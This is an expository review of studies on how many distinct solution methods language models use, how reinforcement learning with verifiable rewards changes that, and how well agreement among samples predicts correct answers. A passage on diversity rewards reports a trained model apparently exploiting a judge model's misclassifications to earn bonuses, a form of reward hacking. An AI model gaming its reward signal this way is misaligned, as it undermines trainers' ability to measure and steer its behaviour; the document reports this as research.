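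The number of branches also depends on the length of the steps and the order in which the program reads the solutions, so the same chains can produce two branches or three. Suppose o4-mini had left all three cases of chain 1 in one long step. If chain 1 entered the tree first, its node would contain all three counts. Each case in chain 3 would match part of that node, and the spurious branch would disappear. If chain 3 entered first, its node would contain only the green case. The rule accepts a step that is part of a node but not one that contains the node and more, so the long step would not match and the chains would separate again.

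RPD depends on the same kind of choice, since a three-step summary may omit a distinction that a five-step summary would keep. When a 7-billion-parameter summariser replaced the 14-billion-parameter one, models trained on the selected solutions did about equally well. This supports using RPD to choose training data, but it doesn't show that a given pair of solutions would get the same score with either summariser.

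A judge also becomes less reliable if a model can learn what the judge rewards. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model to produce solutions that a Qwen judge would place in different groups, the number of methods fell by 18% according to that judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in the training. A count of methods is most reliable when the judge had no role in producing the solutions.

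Even an accurate judge needs a rule for how different two methods must be to count as separate, and researchers choose different rules. The judge in *Reasoning Path Divergence* treats substitution and elimination as the same method for solving simultaneous equations, but direct casework and complementary counting as different methods. Yang and colleagues group GPT-5.4's solution to the tower problem with casework, but that judge would probably count it as a separate method. Including the extra-cube method, the tower problem has two methods under Yang and colleagues' rule and probably three under the judge's.

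## How many different methods repeated samples contain

The number of methods counted depends on the judge's rule for telling methods apart, so counts are most informative when compared under a single rule. For example, a study could compare a model's methods with those people have found, or compare one model's methods before and after training.

### Sampling the same question again

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) give one of the most direct counts in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with no later training in reasoning, up to 256 attempts at each of 123 recent problems from AIME and HMMT, another American competition. They stopped once they had 32 correct solutions to a problem. GPT-6 Luna summarised the final approach of each solution, and GPT-6.1 Sol sorted the summaries into methods. On average, 32 correct solutions to a problem contained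 1.86 different methods.

The average covers only 27 of the problems because Yeo and colleagues also tested six trained versions of the model and needed 32 correct solutions from every version. Qwen3-4B-Base therefore solved each of the 27 at least an eighth of the time, and the average leaves out the problems it rarely solves. The grouping also depends somewhat on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the same summaries, its groups matched GPT-6.1 Sol's with an adjusted Rand index of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

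Samples with the same number of methods can differ greatly in how often each method appears. Suppose 32 solutions to the tower problem contain two methods, casework and the extra cube. If 31 solutions use casework and one uses the extra cube, five solutions drawn at random will all use casework 84% of the time. If the split is 16 to 16, five solutions will all use the same method only 4% of the time.

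Some problems can be solved in only a few ways. Lee and colleagues searched for problems with at least three workable methods, and 49% qualified in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, 33% in MATH, and 0.7% in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The GSM8K figure is low partly because the search discarded problems with very short solutions. Still, a model that repeats one method on grade-school problems may have few others to use.

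Models also leave available methods unused. Each of 150 of the qualifying MATH problems had at least three methods, but 16 correct samples per problem contained an average of 2.30 methods for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.96 for the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

### Asking for several methods

Ordinary samples show which methods a model tends to use, but it may be able to use others. To find out, Yang and colleagues gave 80 AMC and AIME problems to four leading models of early 2026, asking once for a solution and once for several distinct methods. For comparison, they collected 217 methods, or 2.71 per problem, from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people post and discuss solutions.

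| Model | Problems solved, one solution requested | Valid methods, several requested | In the human set | Not in the human set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 184 | 150 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 128 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 130 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 100 | 10 |

The last column adds up to 89, but the models found some of the same methods, and only 50 of them are distinct.

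Yang and colleagues conclude that the models are nearly perfect at finding answers but can use fewer methods than people can. However, the comparison favours people, because the human set pools the work of many contributors, while each model answered once. Together, the four models produced 175 of the human methods and the 50 others, for a total of 225, slightly more than the human total. The models' training data may also have included some of the human solutions, since the website is public.

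The four models together found 36 of the 37 human methods in algebra but only 38 of 53 in geometry. Claude alone found 16 of the geometry methods. When asked for several methods, Claude gave at least one correct answer on 69 problems, down from 76 when asked for one solution.

The prompt set no target number and asked the models to be concise, so a model may have stopped before it ran out of methods. To check this, Yang and colleagues repeated the request twice more on 20 of the problems, which had 55 human methods. DeepSeek found 28 of these in its first run, 36 in two runs and 38 in three. Gemini, the strongest model, found 39 in three. The four models' tallies, which include methods outside the human set, rose by a combined 23 in the second run and 10 in the third. A single response therefore understates how many methods a model can find, but the gains from repeating the request shrink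 quickly.

These figures aren't comparable with the 1.86 methods from ordinary sampling, because the models, problems and judges all differ. Yang and colleagues did not count methods in repeated ordinary samples, so their results don't show how many of its methods each model would use without being asked. Gemini's methods for the tower problem included the extra cube, but if a model uses that method only when asked, agreement among its ordinary samples hasn't been checked against it.

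### What training does to the count

Most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and the training makes chains with correct answers more likely. Lee and colleagues measured how this affects the number of methods. They drew 64 samples per problem, kept the M correct ones, and had GPT-5.2 sort them into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. The expected number of methods in 16 correct samples is then

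Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the chance that at least one of the 16 comes from group i. If 38 of 40 correct solutions use casework and 2 use the extra cube, the expected number is 1.65. If the 40 are evenly split, it is almost exactly 2. A method that the model hardly ever uses therefore counts for less.

The standard form of RLVR in these experiments is GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Lee and colleagues also tested three versions that add a reward for variety, measured by embeddings, wording or equations.

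| Training | Methods, Qwen2.5-3B | Methods, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| With a reward for different embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| With a reward for different wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| With a reward for different equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

GRPO nearly doubled the accuracy of single chains on OlympiadBench, from 15.2% to 27.8% for the 3B model and from 19.1% to 37.1% for the 7B model, but both models used fewer methods afterwards. The 3B result is well supported. Every version averaged between 1.61 and 1.75 methods over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and GRPO still lowered the count, from 2.13 to 1.79, when Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge. The 7B model's drop is less certain because it is only 0.2 and comes from a single run.

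### Why rewards for variety failed

The rewards for variety increased the kind of variety they measured. Lee and colleagues compared an early stage of training with a late one to find out where the increase came from. Differences in wording can grow because solutions with the same method become less alike, because solutions with different methods become less alike, or because more pairs of solutions use different methods. About 81% of the growth came from solutions with the same method becoming less alike. The share of distinct equations also rose sharply among solutions that shared a method, but stayed about the same in sets that mixed two methods.

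A likely reason is that rewording a solution or rewriting its equations is easier than finding another method and earns the same reward.

The obvious remedy is to reward different methods directly. During training, Lee and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to group correct solutions by method, and gave each solution in a group of n a bonus based on 1/√n. For eight correct solutions, the bonuses add up to 2.8 if they form one group, 4 if they form two equal groups, and 8 if each solution is in its own group. The total bonus therefore rises whenever the Qwen model classifies a method as new, even if the classification is wrong.

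The trained 3B model seems to have learned to exploit such mistakes, because GPT-5.2's count of methods fell far more than the Qwen judge's. GPT-5.2 counted 1.43 methods at the end of training, fewer than the 1.79 under plain GRPO. Two other formulas for the bonus gave similar results. The exploit did little to raise even the Qwen judge's count, which also fell, to about the same level as under plain GRPO.

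Yeo and colleagues had more success with a method that doesn't measure variety. It gives extra reinforcement to tokens in correct solutions where the model was unsure what to write next, and extra punishment to tokens in incorrect solutions where the model was confident. This should make unusual routes that work more common and habitual mistakes rarer. On the 27 problems with 32 correct solutions from every version of the model, the average number of methods per problem rose from 1.86 to 2.42, or about 15 more methods in total. Plain GRPO lowered the average to 1.74, or about three fewer methods in total, which could easily be chance.

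This training did not use the judges, so the model could not have learned their quirks. The evidence comes from the method's own inventors and a small set of problems, but it suggests that training on correct answers does not have to reduce the number of different methods in the samples.

### Narrower choices, fewer errors

Saha and colleagues studied the choices a model makes within a solution instead of counting finished solutions. They compared RLVR-trained models to *distilled* models, which learn by imitating chains that a stronger model wrote. In two of the four model families, the RLVR model was trained from the distilled model. In the other two, both models were trained separately from the same base model.

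At a branch in one of their trees, they took the reasoning so far and two possible continuations, and measured how strongly a model preferred one of them:

1. For each continuation, average the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. Call the averages S₁ and S₂.
2. Convert these to shares that add up to 1, with P₁ = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) and P₂ = 1 − P₁.
3. Compute the entropy, −P₁ log P₁ − P₂ log P₂.

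This *candidate preference entropy* is 0.693 when the model has no preference and falls towards zero as the preference grows. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.673, and with 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.500.

In all four families, the entropy fell for continuations with different content as well as for those that say the same thing in different words. In three of the families, it fell more when the content differed. If RLVR only taught models a preferred style, the entropy should fall only for rewordings. The average drops across all pairs were small, from 0.006 to 0.035, but the entropy fell in at least 95% of pairs. Because the measure averages over tokens, a small drop can reflect a large difference in how likely the whole continuations are. A drop of 0.006 from no preference means that one continuation's tokens are typically about 1.25 times as likely as the other's, which compounds to a factor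 of more than 80 over 20 tokens.

Direct sampling gave a similar result. When Saha and colleagues drew 128 continuations from each of 200 points, Qwen3-8B produced on average 2.3 fewer distinct continuations after RLVR than before, and Gemma-3-12B produced 8.0 fewer. A drop in distinct continuations does not necessarily mean a loss of methods, since different continuations can belong to the same method.

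Mazes avoid that ambiguity because a program can determine exactly which routes differ and which moves are legal. Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve mazes, then tested it on 500 of them, with and without restrictions on its moves.

| Condition | Distilled | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| Forced off the shortest path | 3.8% | 4.6% |

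When nothing blocked illegal moves, the RLVR model solved more mazes, partly because it tried fewer of them. Once a program blocked those moves for both models, the distilled model did far better, which suggests that it had been trying a wider range of routes, most of which ended in collisions. Forcing the models off the shortest path reduced the RLVR model's successes by 65% and the distilled model's by 50%, which also suggests that RLVR had made the model depend more on a single route.

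RLVR also made the models better at recovering from mistakes. At dead ends, where the only useful move was to turn back, the probability of that move rose from 0.7% to 15.4% for Qwen3-8B. In mathematics, the experimenters inserted an irrelevant step from another problem's solution and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The share of attempts that did was 4 to 29 percentage points higher for RLVR models. Greater skill at mathematics may explain some of that gain, but not all of it. Gemma's accuracy without the inserted step was similar before and after RLVR (23.6% and 26.4%), yet the share of those correct answers that stayed correct with the step inserted rose from about 38% to 50%.

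A smaller range of continuations therefore excludes some errors, which makes a single chain more trustworthy. But it also makes a second chain more likely to follow the same route as the first.

### Two paths in one response

Some models explore alternatives within a single response. The Parallel-R1 training procedure teaches a model to open a block of two or more paths during its reasoning and then summarise them. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) reproduced Parallel-R1 in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* and examined 1,156 blocks of two paths each. GPT-5-mini gave 62% of the pairs a similarity score of 0.9 or more.

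In one of their examples, the model had to count the complex numbers z that satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. There are seven, namely zero and six points on the unit circle. An algebra mistake before the block gave the model seven points on the circle instead of six. Both paths then repeated the mistake, and the summary described them as confirming the wrong total of eight.

Qian and colleagues argue that training on final answers causes this, because it reinforces whichever pattern most reliably gives the right answer until every path follows it. The explanation is plausible, but they report no similarity scores from before the training, so the paths may already have been just as similar. The result is also weak evidence about separate samples, which share no earlier text.

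Qian and colleagues tried to make the paths more varied by adding a small reward whenever two paths began with different tokens. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that such a reward would produce only superficial variety, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that paths with different openings can use the same strategy. However, GPT-5-mini rated the new paths as less alike in approach and technique, and average accuracy across the mathematics tests rose from 49.3% to 51.3%.

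### Whether falling pass@k means lost diversity

Counting the different methods in a set of samples is laborious, so researchers often measure pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem it solves 5% of the time has a pass@64 of 96%.

Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and after training it solves them 95% and 0% of the time. Its average pass@1 rises from 32.5% to 47.5%, but its average pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%.

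Yue and colleagues started the dispute in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. Saha and colleagues summarise the paper as claiming that models trained with RLVR benefit less from extra samples than their base models do, and that RLVR doesn't produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

One objection to pass@k is that it gives credit for lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 1% of samples has a pass@256 of 92%. Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a sample as correct only if its answer was right and a judge model accepted its reasoning. According to Saha and colleagues, this showed that RLVR models reason more soundly than their base models, but the mathematics results were mixed on how the measure grows with k.

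Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@k should not be used to infer diversity. They liken the decline in pass@k to overtraining, and propose giving more weight to problems the model rarely solves. Some of Lee and colleagues' results fit that comparison. When they doubled the length of GRPO training for the 3B model, single-chain accuracy rose further, from 27.8% to 31.4%, but pass@32 fell from 64.4% to 63.7% and the number of methods from 1.79 to 1.45.

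Other results show that pass@k and the number of methods can move in opposite directions. In the first 100 steps of that training, pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4% while the number of methods fell, although the two were measured on different problems. These results are compatible because a model that loses the extra-cube method but keeps casework still solves the tower problem, so its pass@k need not change.

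RLVR does not always lower pass@k. In Yeo and colleagues' tests, plain GRPO raised average pass@32 from 48.9% to 50.4% for a 4B model but lowered it from 54.7% to 52.2% for an 8B model. Their own variant raised it to 61.3% for the 4B model and 65.5% for the 8B model. A decline may therefore come from the particular training method used.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to examine the problems that a base model solves occasionally and its trained version never does, because these problems lower pass@k. Yeo and colleagues' count of methods can't include them, since it covers only problems that every version solved at least 32 times. For each such problem, researchers could draw several hundred samples from the model before and after training, discard correct answers with invalid reasoning, and have a judge not used in the training sort the remaining attempts, including the unsuccessful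 ones, by method.

If the base model's valid solutions use methods that the trained model no longer tries, the decline reflects lost diversity. The tester could then ask the trained model to use one of those methods. If it succeeds, training has changed which methods it chooses but not which ones it can carry out. If the trained model still tries the base model's methods but makes mistakes in carrying them out, it has lost skill rather than variety. If hardly any of the base model's correct answers have valid reasoning behind them, there was little diversity or skill to lose.

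Testing the claim that RLVR discovers nothing new requires the opposite comparison. A method that is common after training but absent from a very large number of samples taken before training would be strong evidence against the claim.

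## How well agreement predicts correct answers

The direct way to test whether agreement is evidence of a correct answer is to compare agreement with accuracy on questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues did this mainly on grade-school arithmetic, with models from 2022. Later studies used harder questions and newer models, and their results seem to conflict. In some, agreement separates right answers from wrong ones well, but in others about half of the answers with high agreement are wrong.

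### An audit with 265,000 samples

The largest of these studies, Ding's, used the coursework of 53 graduate students in computer science. The students put questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME to models in the GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times at temperature 1. Each student compared two conditions on the same questions: the nano model against the larger mini, mini with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. An average of 2.5 students sampled each question under each condition. Together, the students produced 5,300 sets of 50 samples, or 265,000 in all.

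For each set, Ding recorded the agreement and whether the most common answer was correct. The rank correlation between the two, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly, was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, so agreement predicts correctness only weakly.

GPT-4.1 had the weakest correlation on both tests. On GPQA it reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those, compared with 52% of all cases. Learning that agreement was high therefore raised the chance of a right answer only from 48% to 52%. High agreement occurred in about 83% of the cases where the most common answer was right and 71% of those where it was wrong. The ratio of these rates is 1.17, the same as in the weaker of the two Bayesian examples above, where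 high agreement was almost useless.

These figures are weaker evidence about chains of thought than they seem, because the students did not prompt GPT-4.1 to reason step by step. When they gave mini a chain-of-thought prompt, the error rate among its high-agreement answers on GPQA fell from 39% to 28%. The correlation also rose from 0.26 to 0.38, though this change was borderline significant.

The students also wrote their own prompts and kept no record of the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions with fixed versions and a single prompt. Again, the more self-consistent model was no more accurate. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and mini on 63%, but both models' votes were right 48% of the time.

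GPT-4.1, which Ding calls a frontier model, no longer is one. By September 2026 the best score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45%, and the company had stopped running the test on new models because scores had saturated. A somewhat more recent exploratory check took ten samples from each of three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less self-consistent but more accurate, and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The answer chosen by vote was right on 58% of the questions for Opus and 63% for Sonnet. These scores are so far below the leaderboard's that the set-up may have lowered them.

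### Shuffling the options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question should not change the answer, so it directly tests whether a model relies on one kind of shallow cue. Ding used 48 GPQA questions, with the correct answer appearing 12 times in each of the four positions. For each question, Ding drew 50 samples from mini and 50 from GPT-4.1 on the original order and on each of two random reorderings. The same option, identified by content, won the vote in all three orders on only 35% of the questions with mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. On the other questions, the order of the options helped to decide the answer.

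Mini's vote was right 50% of the time in the original order and 29% after shuffling, while GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, mini's 95% intervals overlap (35% to 65% and 19% to 41%), so the size of its drop is uncertain. The cause is also unclear. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, but this should lower accuracy equally before and after shuffling, since a quarter of the correct answers were already in position D.

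The changes of winner are therefore better evidence of a positional cue than the drop in accuracy. They would be even stronger evidence if they were common among questions with high agreement, because overturning a 90% majority takes a strong preference for one position, while a slight preference is enough to change the winner when two options are nearly tied.

### The same wrong answer from different people and models

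GPT-4.1's confident errors on GPQA questions often recurred when different students asked the same question. Ding counted a question as confidently wrong for a student if the model's agreement was at least 80% and no more than 30% of the samples were correct. Half of the questions were confidently wrong for at least one student, and 28% were confidently wrong for every student who sampled them. The cause must therefore lie mostly in the model or the question, rather than in chance sampling or one student's prompt. A few of the questions seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer, so the model may not have been at fault on those.

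Models from different companies made some of the same mistakes. On 15 of 46 questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%), compared with an expected 31% given how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet chose the same wrong option on 71% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with an expected 38%. For GPT-4.1 and Opus, the rate was 50%, compared with an expected 27%, but they were both wrong on only 12 questions, so chance could explain the difference.

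Much larger datasets show the same tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

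Models can choose the same wrong answer without sharing training data if one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, as is often the case on professional exams. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and suggests that tempting options are often the cause. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

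Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues used one way of reading models' internal states and measured an average error correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both models would accept a false claim 9.8% of the time if they came from the same family and 8.2% if they came from different families. Pairing models from different families therefore helps only slightly, and choosing more accurate models can help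 more. If each model accepted 10% of false claims instead of 20%, both would accept a false claim 4.2% of the time at a correlation of 0.36.

### Errors repeated in every sample

A score based on agreement is least likely to detect an error when all the samples contain it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They tested how well semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, distinguishes such errors from correct answers. Across four open models and two sets of factual questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 and was below 0.5 in six of the eight tests. For errors that varied between samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

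A score below chance follows almost directly from the definition. When the samples behind a wrong answer all mean the same thing, their entropy is zero, so a correct answer can tie with that error but never have lower entropy. If 90% of correct answers also have zero entropy, then 90% of comparisons are ties, which count as half, and the detector ranks the other 10% in the wrong order, giving an AUROC of 0.45.

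The low AUROCs therefore show that the detector works as designed, and it is more important to know how common these errors are. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On the science questions in SciQ, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Unanimous mistakes may thus make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. For example, if a small model makes 40 errors and a larger one makes 20, with 10 unanimous in each case, the larger model is more accurate, but a check based on agreement would miss half of its errors rather than a quarter.

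Tan and colleagues also found that different models seldom repeat one another's self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This percentage isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues included those that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently. Tan and colleagues also used free-text answers, which leave more ways of being wrong than three options do. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's self-consistent errors, mostly by getting those questions right.

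### A vote that hurts most problems and raises the average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how voting affects accuracy on individual questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions at least 64 times. Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

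Both results can hold because the losses are smaller than the gains. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them the model is right 15% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer, and on the other four it is right 60% of the time. A single sample is right 33% of the time on average. With enough samples, the vote is always wrong on the six questions and always right on the four, so its accuracy is 40%. Voting lowers accuracy on 60% of the questions, by 15 points each, and raises it on the rest by 40 points each.

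Voting hurts only where some wrong answer is more common than the right one. The right answer must then have a probability below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. Where voting helps, the right answer may need only slightly more than 25% to lead on a four-option question, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. Bahuguna's data fit these limits, with largest losses of 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and largest gains of 66 for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

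The headline figure also mostly reflects the models' low accuracy. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and on nearly all of these, voting lowers an already small chance of being right, though it can't lower a chance of zero. If a model's vote were right on 95% of the questions, this effect could not occur on many more than 5% of them.

In Bahuguna's test, checking whether samples agreed saved computation but did not identify the questions on which voting was a mistake. The rule draws eight samples, accepts the leading answer if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise votes among 64. For both models, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting among 64, and it used 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama.

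### Agreement as a way of ranking answers

The most favourable figures come from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, which compared twelve signals of confidence in eight open models, with eight samples per question. Agreement was the strongest single signal. Its AUROC over all five test sets combined was between 0.845 and 0.898 for every model, so a correct answer usually had higher agreement than an incorrect one.

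The study ran two of its models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning mode on and off. The table gives the AUROC of agreement on MATH-500 (open-ended answers), GPQA Diamond (four options per question) and MMLU-Pro (ten options per question).

| Model | Reasoning mode | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.918 | 0.742 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.952 | 0.735 | 0.852 |
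| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.939 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.956 | 0.772 | 0.868 |

Agreement predicts correct answers much better on MATH-500 than on GPQA. It also predicted them slightly better with reasoning switched off, both on MATH-500 and on the other four sets combined. This fits the finding that reasoning makes wrong answers match more often. The advantage with reasoning off is less certain, because it appeared on only three of the five sets individually.

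A high AUROC did not lead to better decisions. The study tried seven ways of weighting votes by signals of confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test set. None was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56.3% of cases.

A signal can rank questions well without showing which answer to a particular question is right. Bahuguna found this with a signal other than agreement, the gap in log-probability between the option letter that Qwen2.5-7B chose and the next most likely letter. Across all questions, the gap was large for 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones. When Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples for the same question, the difference disappeared. The gap helped a little to distinguish easy questions from hard ones,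 but voting requires choosing between answers to the same question.

### The ceiling that lucky guesses impose

Part of the gap between MATH-500 and GPQA comes from guessing. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* derives the highest AUROC that any signal can then reach:

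1. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest.
2. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c).
3. Of its correct answers, a share K/a come from knowledge. A perfect signal ranks all of these above every wrong answer.
4. The other correct answers, a share (1 − K)c/a, are lucky guesses. Against a wrong answer, which is an unlucky guess, the signal ranks them correctly half the time.

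The ceiling is therefore

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly, not counting responses that named none of the options. With c = 0.25, K is 0.136/0.75, or 18.1%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would know the answer to 181 and guess on 819, getting about 205 of those right by luck. So 53% of its 386 correct answers would be lucky guesses, and the ceiling on AUROC is 0.47 + 0.53/2 = 0.735. The AUROC of agreement was 0.605, which is a better result against a maximum of 0.735 than against a maximum of 1.

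Open-ended answers have almost no such ceiling. At the same accuracy on a test with 1,000 possible answers, lucky guesses would make up less than 0.2% of correct answers, and the ceiling would be 0.999.

Guessing explains only part of the shortfall. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B had a ceiling of 0.902 on GPQA and 0.989 on MMLU-Pro, but agreement reached only 0.742 and 0.723. The ceiling is correct only if the model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer. If it favors a particular wrong option instead, it does worse than chance on those questions, so fewer of its correct answers are lucky and a perfect signal could exceed the calculated ceiling. Agreement would not help in that case, because the samples would agree on the wrong option.

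### Reconciling the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of metric. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of answers that are right, while a user wants to know how often a high-agreement answer is right. Suppose a model has high agreement on 80% of the questions it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. If "high" and "low" are the only levels, the AUROC is 0.85. But if the model gets only 100 of 1,000 questions right, 80 right answers and 90 wrong ones have high agreement, so most high-agreement answers are wrong.

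Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found the opposite with two strong models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 finance questions. They compared each answer with the answers to three altered versions of the question, which changed details such as the wording or the order of the options, so their consistency score measures stability under edits more than agreement among repeated samples. Of 23,170 results, 20,792 had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and 1,213 of these were wrong. Among the other 2,378 results, 801 were wrong.

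Answers with high consistency were right 94% of the time, compared with 66% for those with low consistency, so the odds of an error were about eight times higher when consistency was low. But 60% of all errors still had high consistency, because nine tenths of all the results did.

The next table compares several of these results. High agreement means at least 80% in Ding's data, at least 75% in Bahuguna's, and a consistency score of at least 0.8 in Zhang and colleagues'. The ratio is the rate of high agreement among right answers divided by the rate among wrong ones. Some entries are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

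| Model and test | Right overall | Right, if agreement is high | Right, if agreement is low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 31% | 29% | 32% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 37% | 53% | 30% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA, direct answers | 48% | 52% | 35% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPQA, chain of thought | 58% | 72% | 38% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 91% | 94% | 66% | 1.5 |

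High agreement is most trustworthy in the last row, mainly because the models there answered 91% of the questions correctly overall, although the ratio is lower than for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3-8B was barely better than chance on GPQA, and its agreement gave no useful information about whether its answers were correct.

Low agreement can also signal an error more strongly than high agreement signals a correct answer. In the finance data, consistency was low for 7% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A user who checked only the low-consistency answers would review a tenth of the results, catching 40% of the errors and missing the other 60%.

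Difficulty affects both how many errors remain and which ones. GPQA's question writers designed its wrong options to be plausible, and small models often settle on one of them. Stronger models make fewer errors, but Tan and colleagues' results suggest that more of the remaining ones are unanimous.

The effect of answer format is harder to isolate. Open-ended questions reduce lucky guesses and allow a wider range of wrong answers, which fits the higher AUROCs on MATH-500 and Ding's higher correlations on AIME. But these tests also differ from GPQA in subject. In Zhang and colleagues' data, however, 83% of the errors on the one set with free numerical answers had high consistency, compared with between 48% and 60% on the three multiple-choice sets. Samples can reach the same wrong answer to a calculation if they all take the same wrong figure from a financial table.

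*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) removed the difference in subject by asking the same GPQA Diamond questions with and without answer options. The share of questions that every model in the pool got wrong rose from about zero with options to 12.7% without them. Luck can explain much of that increase. If 20 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would be wrong only 0.3% of the time, so at least one would usually be right by chance even on a question that no model can answer. Because Chen compared single answers from many models, the result doesn't show how the format affects agreement among one model's samples.

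### A test of format and difficulty

A similar design could separate the effects of format and difficulty on agreement. Researchers would ask a current reasoning model a large set of questions with carefully checked answers, including some questions harder than those in GPQA. They would ask each question 50 times with answer options and 50 times without, shuffling the options for every sample so that a preference for one position could not produce agreement on one answer. They would also need to measure difficulty independently of the model, for example by the success rate of human experts, because a model's own accuracy on a question partly determines its agreement.

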